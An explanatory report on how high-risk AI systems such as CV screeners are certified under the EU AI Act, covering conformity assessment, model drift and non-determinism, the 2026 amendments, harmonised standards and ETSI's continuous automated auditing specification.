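# Certification and Continuous Automated Testing of High-Risk AI Systems

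## What certification is, and why learned systems are hard to certify

Certification is a written statement by a body independent of both maker and user that something meets stated requirements. Household appliances, radio transmitters and food workers can all be certified. Certification is one form of conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary standard, defines as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object may be a product, process, person or organisation.

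The EU's AI Act applies the idea to artificial intelligence by requiring conformity assessment for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In ICAEW's *How to prepare for the EU AI Act's conformity assessments* (2025), Tim McGarr of the certification company BSI traces the procedure largely to product-testing regulation. Product testing developed around objects that change little after they leave the factory. Many AI systems learn their behaviour from data, vary from run to run and change after release, so the result of a single check may soon be out of date. One proposed solution is to keep testing the system automatically, under independent control, for as long as it is in use. It is still unsettled how far a certificate can rely on such testing.

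### Who assesses, and what they do

The vocabulary standard classifies assessors by their relation to the object being assessed. A first party makes or supplies the object. A second party has an interest in using it, such as a large buyer that audits its suppliers. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the object. A consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under the maker's control still carries out a first-party assessment. Only a third party's statement about a product or organisation counts as certification. The maker's own statement is a declaration. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes declarations as suitable where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with faulty products.

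Assessors gather evidence through testing, inspection and audits. Testing measures one or more characteristics by a set procedure. Inspection examines an item and judges it against requirements, often relying heavily on professional judgement. Carnahan and Phelps caution that an inspection result generally covers only the items inspected or the batch they came from. An audit examines records and other information to establish how far an organisation or product meets requirements set in advance. Certification also requires someone to review the findings, decide whether they suffice and issue a statement that the requirements are met, so a laboratory's measurement report is not a certificate by itself.

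An accreditation body vouches for the competence and impartiality of certifiers and laboratories, but does not examine the products they certify or test.

Buyers easily confuse management-system certificates with product certificates. A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs part of its business, including its policies, internal audits, reviews and corrective measures. ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, is the best-known basis for one. ISO's *Competency or management system based standards?* (2021) states that certification covers the management system, not the organisation or its products. A software firm could therefore hold a valid quality-management certificate while its current product ranks job candidates badly. A product certificate covers the product itself, but is only as good as the requirements behind it. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a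 coffee-pot standard that covers the safety of the cord but not the heating element. Meeting that standard would not show that the pot is safe.

### The pressure valve

A relief valve lets steam out of a boiler when the pressure rises too high. If it releases less steam than the capacity stamped on its nameplate, the boiler may burst. In the 1930s the US National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors sponsored tests at Ohio State University that found large differences between stamped and actual capacities. The certification programme that followed still runs, and the National Board's *Pressure Relief Device Certification Administrative Requirements* sets out its steps.

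Reviewers first check a valve's design against a written construction code, and an approved laboratory then tests samples. Under one of the methods in the boiler-code text that the Wisconsin Legislature publishes, the manufacturer submits at least nine valves, three in each of three sizes, set at different pressures. The laboratory measures the flow through each valve and divides it by the theoretical flow, which is calculated from the valve's dimensions and the pressure. Each ratio must be within 5% of the average, so if the average is 0.90, every ratio must be between 0.855 and 0.945. If a valve falls outside that range, two more are tested in its place, and continued failure is a ground for refusing the design. The certified coefficient K is 0.9 times the average, or 0.81 in this example, and the rated capacity of any valve of that design may not exceed K times its theoretical flow.

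This is a type test, in which a few specimens represent a whole design. Testing nine valves is enough to certify thousands because the copies vary very little, a physical formula extends the results to untested sizes and pressures, and the 10% deduction leaves a margin. The programme also includes modest follow-up. A National Board representative picks two production valves for testing before the manufacturer may use the Board's mark. Permission lasts six years, and renewal requires repeating the tests. Any modification that affects flow or performance requires another review.

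The arrangement depends on four assumptions: a written specification defines what a good valve does, every copy matches the design that passed, a valve that behaved properly in the laboratory will behave the same way next time, and the conditions of use are known. On the last assumption, the National Board states in its public register that capacities are "certified only for the conditions under which obtained" and may not hold where there is back-pressure on the outlet.

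Ordinary software was already hard to certify this way before machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on conformity assessment by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes how assessors handled medical devices containing software under the EU's earlier directives. Because nobody can test software exhaustively, the assessors expected to examine the maker's whole quality system, including how it developed the software and monitored it after sale. Learned systems cannot be tested exhaustively either, and they raise further problems.

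### A CV screener has no full specification

Suppose an employer uses a language model, hosted by an outside supplier, to compare CVs with a job description and return a score or a shortlist. Critics often call such a tool "unpredictable", a word that covers four difficulties with different causes and remedies.

The most basic difficulty is that nobody wrote down the rules the tool applies. Its developers trained a model on data and then looked at what it could do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes capabilities as discovered after training, whereas conventional engineering defines them beforehand. An aviation report on neural networks, quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". An assessor cannot trace a requirement such as "prefer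 the better-qualified candidate" to lines of code that implement it.

The requirement itself is incomplete. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets out two rules that any valid screener must follow. If candidate A has all of B's job-relevant qualifications and at least one more, the screener must prefer A. If the two have identical relevant qualifications, it must treat them as equal. These rules are hard to dispute, but they don't cover most real pairs, in which one applicant might have more experience and the other a better degree. On constructed pairs with a clear winner, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose correctly 96% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, and many of the other models did not exceed 95%. Castleman and colleagues regard a high score as necessary but not sufficient for validity, which seems right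 because the test covers only cases where the correct answer is known.

People can disagree about CVs even when the differences between them are controlled. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, built 210 CVs for 14 jobs by removing required qualifications from a baseline or adding preferred ones. They asked 15 domain experts to check the variants, and average agreement was 81%. They also ran four models on the CVs. For a software engineering job, one model's mean score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed, but it still shortlisted the weakened CV every time. When the models compared two CVs, all four favoured the one that came second, and two of them picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM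 Screening*, likewise found that decisions changed when the same qualifications were worded or laid out differently.

No one would have thought to put "ignores the order of the CVs" in a specification before somebody found the fault. There is also no counterpart to the valve's flow formula, so good results on two CVs are weak evidence of how the system will handle a third that lies, in some sense, between them.

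### The same input can give different outputs

Some learned systems are also non-deterministic, meaning they can give different answers to the same input. Roy and colleagues ran every CV 20 times at "temperature 0", the setting meant to suppress randomness, because answers still varied between calls. The amount of variation differs by model. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports mostly good agreement over three runs, but poor agreement for a few systems.

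The order effect above differs from non-determinism, because a perfectly repeatable program could favour the second CV every time, and running it again would only confirm the fault. A non-deterministic system can give different outputs for the same input even when nobody has changed it, so a candidate near the cut-off may pass on one run and fail on the next. A single successful laboratory test therefore shows only that the system can pass the test. The requirement has to be stated as a rate, such as the share of cases with unacceptable output, and the assessor has to estimate that rate from repeated runs.

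### The system changes under the same name

Unlike a valve's nameplate, the name of a hosted model often doesn't refer to a fixed design. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that suppliers change model weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address that customers call, whereas conventional software components have version numbers and customers choose when to update. To see how often this happens, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 such addresses from ten providers every hour for more than four months, comparing the probabilities that the models gave to a single word fragment. It flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 addresses. No supplier confirmed them, and a shift in probabilities need not change a result such as a shortlist.

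*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined how such changes affect an audit that people already rely on. In a task similar to hiring, models decided whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025 and again a year later. By then, suppliers had retired two of the original four models and withdrawn a third from the access route used for the audit. The fourth was still available under its old name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. That preference appeared in every model at every date, so the old audit was still right about its direction but overstated its size. Suppliers' promised notice periods ranged from none to six months, while New York City lets employers rely on a bias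 audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

Facchini distinguishes "version drift", where the supplier changes how it serves the same model, from "product drift", where the name comes to refer to another model or to none. Both are changes in the system, and an employer that runs its own copy of a model can prevent them by not changing it.

Replacing the model can change a system's decisions even when the new model is just as good. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated a model's own "shortlist" answers from its "reject" answers ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100, depending on the model. A CV that scores 60 would be above the cut-off for one model and below it for another. Certification therefore has to cover the whole configuration, which consists of the model version, prompts, settings, tools and decision rule. Two employers who buy the same product but write different prompts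 do not have identical copies for the purposes of a type test.

### The world changes around the system

Freezing everything does not help with drift, which is a change in the inputs a system meets or in how those inputs relate to correct outputs. Cover letters are an unusually clear example. In April 2023 the job platform Freelancer.com gave some users a button that wrote a letter tailored to the job. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) analysed 5.8 million applications from before and after the button was introduced. The correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer responded fell by 52%, while the correlation between the applicant's reputation score and a response rose by 22%. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used a different measure of tailoring on the same platform and found that employers valued tailoring before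 language models arrived but not after.

The employers in both studies were people, and their responses are only an indirect guide to who was good at the job. Even so, an automated screener that had learned from employers' responses in early 2023, and had not been changed since, would probably have kept rewarding tailored letters after employers stopped trusting them.

### One audit or continuous assessment

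A one-off audit describes a system's configuration on a particular date, and conventional certification has never relied on that alone. The ISO/IEC vocabulary standard also includes suspension, withdrawal, and surveillance, which means systematically repeating the assessment to keep a certificate valid. Continuous assessment takes surveillance much further by using software to measure the system repeatedly against preset thresholds and update its conformity status each time. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) likens this shift to replacing a certificate with a claim that has a stated confidence and a limited period of validity.

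In continuous testing, some checks can run only on a schedule or after a change. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, distinguishes calendar-based reviews, constant monitoring, scheduled attempts to challenge the system's controls, and reassessment after an event such as a model change. Its suggested intervals are illustrative and not yet based on data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would set the interval according to what is being assessed, with occasional deep reviews of a company's governance and immediate reviews after a new release or an incident. It also proposes "live certification", which flags or downgrades a certificate when the assumptions behind it materially change. Facchini also wants model changes to trigger new audits, which would require suppliers to announce those changes and label every response with a version.

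Repetition helps with some of the four difficulties more than others. Repeated runs can measure non-determinism. A fixed set of test CVs, rerun every night, has a good chance of catching a supplier's update that alters decisions. The same set would miss the cover-letter problem, because the test letters would still date from before the writing tool. Catching drift requires fresh cases from actual use and someone to judge what the right answers were. More frequent testing does not help with the missing specification. An automated test compares results with a threshold that somebody chose, and if nobody thought to vary the order of the CVs, the test will not detect a fault that depends on that order, however often it runs.

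Evidence on how far certification can rely on such testing comes from several kinds of sources. Legal texts and standards establish what counts as proof today. A published technical specification and a few engineering prototypes show how continuous assessment should work, and statistical theory shows the limits of what test cases can prove, however many are run. Laboratory experiments help show whether automated tests give repeatable and valid results. Field studies of audits and trial assessments show what happens when outsiders try to check real systems, and at what cost. Regulated products already in use in medicine, aviation and driving have the longest track record.

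## What European law and standards accept as proof of conformity

Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk AI systems assess conformity themselves, without a certificate from an outside body. The provider of a CV screener, for example, checks its own product, signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark. Certification by a notified body is compulsory mainly for some biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices. Neither procedure is mandatory yet, because the rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028. The legal text already sets out what a declaration or certificate will attest and how much testing must support it.

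An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, education, law enforcement and biometrics. Annex I lists EU product laws. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product governed by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third party to assess the product. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as CV screeners normally do.

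### Requirements without pass marks

Articles 9 to 15 contain the technical requirements. The table summarises them from the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system.

| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Test the system before release. |
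| 10. Data | Use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Check them for bias. |
| 11. Technical documentation | Before release, write a file that demonstrates compliance, and keep it up to date. |
| 12. Record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically throughout its life. |
| 13. Transparency | Give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks, and any changes planned in advance. |
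| 14. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each and perform consistently throughout the system's life. |

None of these articles sets a pass mark. Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The law therefore accepts a failure rate as a form of proof, so not every run has to succeed, which suits non-deterministic systems. But the provider chooses the metric and the threshold. Article 15 requires the provider to publish the accuracy level in the instructions, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. An assessor of a CV screener therefore has to judge whether a target of, say, 90% was reasonable, without the kind of tolerance that a boiler inspector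 can look up for a valve.

The Act permits continuous testing but does not require it. Risk management must be a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. Article 17, on the provider's quality management system, requires written procedures for tests before, during and after development, including how often they are run. A provider could specify nightly or yearly tests. ETSI, a European standards body, has published TS 104 008, a specification for the more frequent kind of testing.

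### The provider's own check

Internal control, the self-assessment route, takes up a few lines in Annex VI of the original Act, which AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) reproduces. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that its design process and post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation. It then signs the EU declaration of conformity and keeps the file for ten years.

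In ISO/IEC vocabulary, a declaration based on internal control is a first-party declaration, however thorough the provider is. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires internal control for every Annex III use except biometrics. The Commission may later extend notified-body assessment to those uses, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. For now, the first outsider to read the file on a CV-screening system may be an official from a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale.

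Providers of biometric systems may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission adopts as a substitute. If suitable standards or specifications don't exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, a notified body must assess the system. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

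### What a notified body may demand

The notified-body route, in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, combines an assessment of the quality management system with an examination of each AI system's technical documentation. The body's powers grow in steps:

- It starts with the documentation. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, including by remote connection.
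- It may require more evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- It may demand access to the trained model, including its parameters, only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It must give reasons, and the law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies.

Independent testing is therefore a fallback. A notified body that finds the provider's tests convincing can certify a system without running its own. By contrast, a laboratory tests samples of every relief-valve design. Independent tests may also require data that the provider has never seen. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the association of medical-device notified bodies, anticipates that the association's members will sometimes need independent, well-documented datasets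 for additional tests. Annex VII gives notified bodies access to the provider's data but not to any other data.

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions on the certificate's validity. If the training data fall short, the body must refuse the certificate, and the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the body audits the quality management system periodically and "may" run additional tests on certified systems during those audits. Annex VII sets no interval for the audits and no minimum amount of retesting.

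Article 44 limits certificates to four years for Annex III systems and five years for those under Annex I. A provider can renew a certificate after a reassessment. If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem. Four years is a long time for a system built on a hosted model. Facchini could no longer repeat the audit on most of the models after only one year. The expiry date therefore offers little protection for such systems, and much depends on how the Act handles changes while the certificate is valid.

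### AI inside other regulated products

AI in a medical device or a lift follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product, with the AI Act's requirements added. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in a personal capacity, mapped these procedures product by product in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They found that many do not require any audit or surveillance of the maker's quality management system. Under those procedures, an assessor could approve an AI component without checking how its maker intends to monitor it.

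A week after the article appeared on 17 July 2026, the EU's Official Journal published an amended Article 43(3). It formally closes much of the gap by requiring an assessment of the quality management system for these products too and applying Annex VII's rules on periodic audits.

Another criticism by Jacobs and colleagues still holds. Whether AI in a product counts as high-risk depends on whether the law governing that product requires a third-party assessment, and legislators often wrote those requirements without machine learning in mind. Most custom-made medical devices need no such assessment, and these can include custom-made software whose diagnostic or treatment advice could contribute to a death.

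### Logs and monitoring after release

Logs under Article 12 must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring. The Act lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use, the reference database and the people who verified a match, but has no such list for a CV screener. Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. An auditor in the second year of a four-year certificate may therefore find the technical file but not the early logs.

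Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to evaluate the system's "continuous compliance". This is the closest the Act comes to continuous assessment. The provider does the evaluation itself, and Article 72 does not require it to publish the results or send them to a notified body. Outsiders learn of the results through audits, requests from authorities or reports of serious incidents.

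The law leaves most details of monitoring to standards. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (October 2025), a draft standard on quality management, would require providers to define when a system has breached its quality objectives. The trigger might be a single event, a cluster of events, a gradual shift in performance or a result outside a tolerance range. A provider that can't observe the system directly would have to consider putting monitoring requirements in the deployer's instructions. This matters for detecting drift in hiring software, for example, because the employer, unlike the software company, usually learns whether a shortlisted candidate was any good.

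### Three changes to a CV screener

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that "continue to learn" after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC's draft lists what such a description can include: expected changes in performance, a way to tell versions apart, test methods with numerical acceptance limits, and the combined effect of the planned changes. US regulators accept comparable plans for medical devices.

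In the first case, the provider retrains the screener every quarter on recent applications, using the same procedure each time. It releases a new version only if the results stay within limits it wrote down at the first assessment. The rule should not require a new assessment here. A model that changes only when its provider retrains it in-house may not "continue to learn" in the sense of Article 43(4), but even then, the general definition excludes any change planned in the first assessment. If a retrained version misses the limits and the provider releases it anyway, or loosens the limits first, the plan no longer covers that version.

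A supplier's update to the underlying model is harder to specify in advance. The provider can plan a procedure, such as rerunning all its tests before switching versions, but it can't describe a change whose content only the supplier knows. Annex IV, on technical documentation, requires a "detailed description" of pre-determined changes, and a promise to retest probably isn't one. The general definition of substantial modification is more lenient because it excludes foreseen changes, and a provider can certainly foresee that its supplier will update the model at some point.

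If neither reading helps, the answer depends on whether the update affects compliance. To find out, the provider has to know that there was an update and then test the system. Article 25(4) will require a written agreement with suppliers covering the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply, but only once the high-risk rules apply. The July 2026 amendments added this duty to those whose breach can lead to fines. A provider could use the agreement to secure advance notice of updates, though the article does not specifically mention notice.

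A new assessment is most clearly required when the provider changes the intended purpose, for example by selling the screener as a tool for choosing which employees to promote, even if the code is identical. Planning ahead would not avoid this, because a use included in the first assessment would already be part of the assessed purpose. If an employer instead feeds its own staff files into the unmodified screener, it is less clear that anyone has to reassess the system, because the definition of substantial modification starts from "a change to an AI system" and here only the use has changed. The employer is probably still breaking the Act, since deployers must follow the instructions for use.

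### When is a changed system still the same system?

A certificate or declaration covers a particular system, but the Act does not define when a changed system is still the one that was assessed. It defines only when a change requires a new assessment. The screener could go through twelve quarterly retrainings, two new prompts and a replacement model, and none would be a substantial modification if each left its test results within the limits. The original declaration would still stand even though almost nothing that the first assessment examined was still in use.

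The law also uses more than one criterion for changes to a system. Article 43(4) covers changes that affect compliance or purpose, while the transitional rule for older systems, in Article 111(2), covers "significant changes in their designs". Replacing the model could easily be a significant change of design without affecting compliance. The draft standard requires providers to make each version of a system identifiable but only recommends linking that version to the particular models and software inside it.

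The best reply is that product law has never needed to define when a changed product is still the same product. The requirements apply to whatever version is on the market, and Article 43(4) determines only when a system needs a new formal assessment. Under a recital to the original Act, regulators should treat a substantially modified system as a new one. On the notified-body route, the provider must report any change that "could affect" compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a full reassessment or a supplement to the certificate.

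That reply is fairly convincing for certified systems but weaker for internal control, where the provider judges whether its own change affected compliance and nobody reviews that judgement at the time. Providers could partly remedy this by comparing every new version with the one originally assessed as well as with its immediate predecessor, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed. The draft standard mentions the cumulative effect of planned changes, but only as something that documentation "can" include.

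### What the July 2026 amendments changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act before most of its high-risk rules took effect. The legislators adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. Annex III systems must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The preamble attributes the postponement to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements.

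Systems released before those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. A CV screener launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without a conformity assessment if its design does not change significantly. This gives providers a reason to leave an old model alone even when drift makes an update necessary. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

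The amendments narrow the definition of a "safety component". A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. AI used solely for convenience, user assistance, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety is excluded. But a component still qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety, so the change may be smaller than it first appears. The amendments also exclude products that need third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Machinery moves to a separate regime, under which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028.

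Several changes concern notified bodies, which are in short supply:

- Bodies already designated under a product law can, where that law provides for it, use a single application and a unified assessment to qualify under the AI Act.
- Applications must use a list of codes for the kinds of AI that a body is competent to assess, including one for generative AI and one for emerging technologies such as AI agents.
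- Existing product-law bodies may assess AI requirements in the meantime if their current designation already covered certain criteria of independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.
- For some systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office takes responsibility for any compulsory third-party assessment before release and delegates the work to a notified body.

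According to the preamble, the product-law bodies' interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the obligations for Annex I products begin. However, the article itself gives only a deadline for applying and does not state that the power then lapses.

Providers also have less certainty about monitoring than under the original Act, which told the Commission to adopt a binding template for post-market monitoring plans. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 replaces that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules apply. The legislators wanted to let providers tailor their plans, but this will probably make the plans harder to compare.

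### EN 18286 and the missing standards

Because the Act's requirements are general, harmonised standards will determine much of what counts as proof. The first is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July and described it as part of a broader set of standards still in development. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, and Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it became applicable.

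EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work: responsibilities, documentation, suppliers, testing procedures, changes, monitoring and incident reports. According to an annex to the October 2025 draft, the standard is meant to satisfy most of Article 17, the monitoring duty in Article 72, and the opening sentence of Article 11 on drawing up technical documentation. The annex lists none of the substantive requirements on risk, data, oversight or accuracy. The draft does require reproducible test conditions and test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results. For how to test accuracy, it refers to another standard, which is one of those still missing.

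| Subject | Draft standard | Article of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | 10 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | 12 to 14 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 |

Supporting draft standards cover bias, log formats, and evaluation methods for language and image systems. According to the German electrotechnical association VDE, another draft, prEN 18285, is meant to help notified bodies apply Annex VII consistently by setting out assessment phases and the types of evidence needed for each requirement.

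The gaps in the standards affect which conformity assessment route a provider can take. A biometrics company may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 deals almost entirely with other articles, so following it does not qualify a company for internal control. Some product laws similarly let manufacturers avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards, but Article 43(3) now allows this only if such standards or common specifications also cover all the AI requirements. Under these rules, both groups must use a notified body until the missing standards or common specifications are available. Providers of CV-screening systems use internal control either way, but they have no official measure of accuracy to check their systems against.

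ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems, overlaps with EN 18286. The draft of EN 18286 includes a table matching the chapters of the two standards and copies one of ISO/IEC 42001's clauses on documenting failures. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 has done some of the work EN 18286 requires, but its certificate is weak evidence of conformity with the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard cited under the Act, so it creates no presumption of conformity. It also leaves organisations considerable freedom to set their own AI objectives, whereas EN 18286 defines quality as compliance with the Act's requirements. And like any management-system certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not cover the product. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the European accreditation network recommends that bodies carrying out Annex VII assessments meet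 the standard for product certifiers, because the work goes beyond an audit of a management system.

Much therefore depends on the committees that write the standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the committees' work more open. Her criticism concerns the process and is not evidence that any particular standard is too lax. In its reply to her inquiry, which the Ombudsman also published, the Commission said that it reviews each standard before citing it, and that manufacturers who rely on a cited standard are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law. An authority can still rebut this presumption with evidence that a product falls short, but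 in practice it would have to argue against a text that the Commission has approved. That is a good reason to let outsiders see how the committees choose their thresholds and test methods.

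## How continuous automated assessment is specified to work

The AI Act lets a provider choose how often to test a system and what result counts as a pass. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (ETSI TS 104 008, 2026) describes how to make those choices, write them into a file that software can read, and have the software run the tests and update the system's conformity status. The Act does not require this method. ETSI proposes it as a way to meet duties such as post-market monitoring, and thinks future harmonised standards will probably require continuous assessment.

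The method began in cloud computing. *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) describes a pilot in the EU project EU-SEC that tried automated certification on two services for exchanging sensitive personal data between banks and regulators. Software collected evidence from each service through an interface made for auditors, and the pilot's certifying body issued a certificate after evaluating the results. The pilot showed that the method can work, but cloud security is easier to assess than machine learning because many of its requirements can be checked with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a server encrypts the data it stores.

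In a 2023 paper, Knoblauch and Großmann adapted the approach to machine-learning systems. Both worked at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a Berlin research institute that had a key role in writing TS 104 008, according to its *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*. Comparing the paper with the published specification therefore helps show what changed along the way.

### From a legal text to a threshold

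In the first step, scoping, the provider gathers the requirements that apply to the system from laws, standards, contracts and company policies into one document called the Conformity Specification. When requirements conflict, law outranks harmonised standards, which outrank industry practice and internal policy.

The provider then translates each requirement into something a program can measure, a step that ETSI calls operationalization. For the language models that favoured whichever CV came second, a provider might file the fault under the quality dimension "avoidance of unwanted bias" and describe the risk as a shortlist that depends on the order of the CVs. The requirement would be that swapping two CVs does not change the preferred candidate. A suitable metric is the share of pairs in which the preference changes, with a limit of perhaps 2%. For the measurement, a program would run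 500 stored pairs in both orders and count the changes.

ETSI attaches conditions to each link in this chain:

- The quality dimensions must include at least bias, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Every risk needs a requirement or a countermeasure, unless the provider accepts the risk, in which case it drops out of the assessment.
- Every requirement needs a stated test frequency, and the provider must justify each threshold by the system's intended use, its setting and its risk class.
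- The provider must document how each measurement works and how long it will keep the results. It must also identify known sources of uncertainty, including non-determinism in the system and in the test tool.

The finished test specification is a single machine-readable file. It configures the assessment software directly, and a program also turns it into a readable document for people to review. This is an advantage over a paper audit plan because the thresholds people approve and the thresholds the software applies come from the same file.

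### The automated cycle

An assessment cycle is one complete update of the conformity status. Planned triggers include calendar dates and system updates, and every deployment of a new model starts a cycle. Unplanned triggers include significant drift, a drop in performance or a security anomaly. If a supplier changes a hosted model without telling the provider, the calendar is the only planned trigger that still works. The provider would learn of the change at the next scheduled test, or earlier if the results worsened enough to start an unplanned cycle.

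ETSI compares its procedure with a conventional audit under ISO 19011, the international guideline for auditing management systems.

| Step | Conventional audit | Continuous assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Auditors identify them at the start of each audit. | The organisation keeps a standing document. |
| Planning | Auditors weigh the risks and write an audit plan. | The provider also defines metrics and thresholds and sets up the software. |
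| Evidence | Auditors interview staff, observe work and read documents during a set period. | Software collects logs, model parameters, data samples and test results. |
| Findings | Auditors judge the evidence against the criteria. | Software compares each result with its threshold. |
| Reporting | Auditors issue a formal report at the end. | Software issues a report and an updated status in every cycle. |
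| Follow-up | Auditors later verify that the organisation has corrected the faults. | The next cycle measures the system again. |

Automated assessment is faster than a conventional audit and applies the same rule every time, but it omits the interviews, in which an auditor may hear about a problem that nobody had thought to measure. Conventional audits are usually six to twelve months apart, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*. Automated assessment eliminates these gaps only for faults that its metrics cover, although the paper claims that it eliminates them without this limit.

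Each report maps the results to the original requirements, links to the evidence and gives a status of compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. The provider gets all the detail, including its design decisions. A conformity assessment body gets the test protocols, results and audit logs, while a regulator gets the status, the deviations and the legal requirements they relate to. People affected by the system, such as job applicants, get public summaries on fairness, transparency and safety.

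### Two worked examples

An annex to the specification follows two hypothetical systems from requirement to report. One is an assistant that reads customers' support tickets, summarises them and drafts replies for a human agent. The other forecasts next week's sales of thousands of products so that an online retailer can plan its stock.

| | Support assistant | Demand forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sources | AI Act, Article 15; GDPR, Article 25 | AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 |
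| Quality dimensions | Privacy, accountability | Robustness, accuracy |
| Requirement | No clear-text personal data in answers or logs | Detect and address significant drift |
| Metric | Share of outputs and log entries with detected personal data | Population stability index |
| Threshold | At most 0.5% | At most 0.20 |
| Measurement | A model that recognises names, plus a search for patterns such as email addresses | A comparison of inputs in the training data with recent inputs |
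| Frequency | Weekly and at each deployment | Daily and at each deployment |
| Evidence kept for | 180 days | 365 days |
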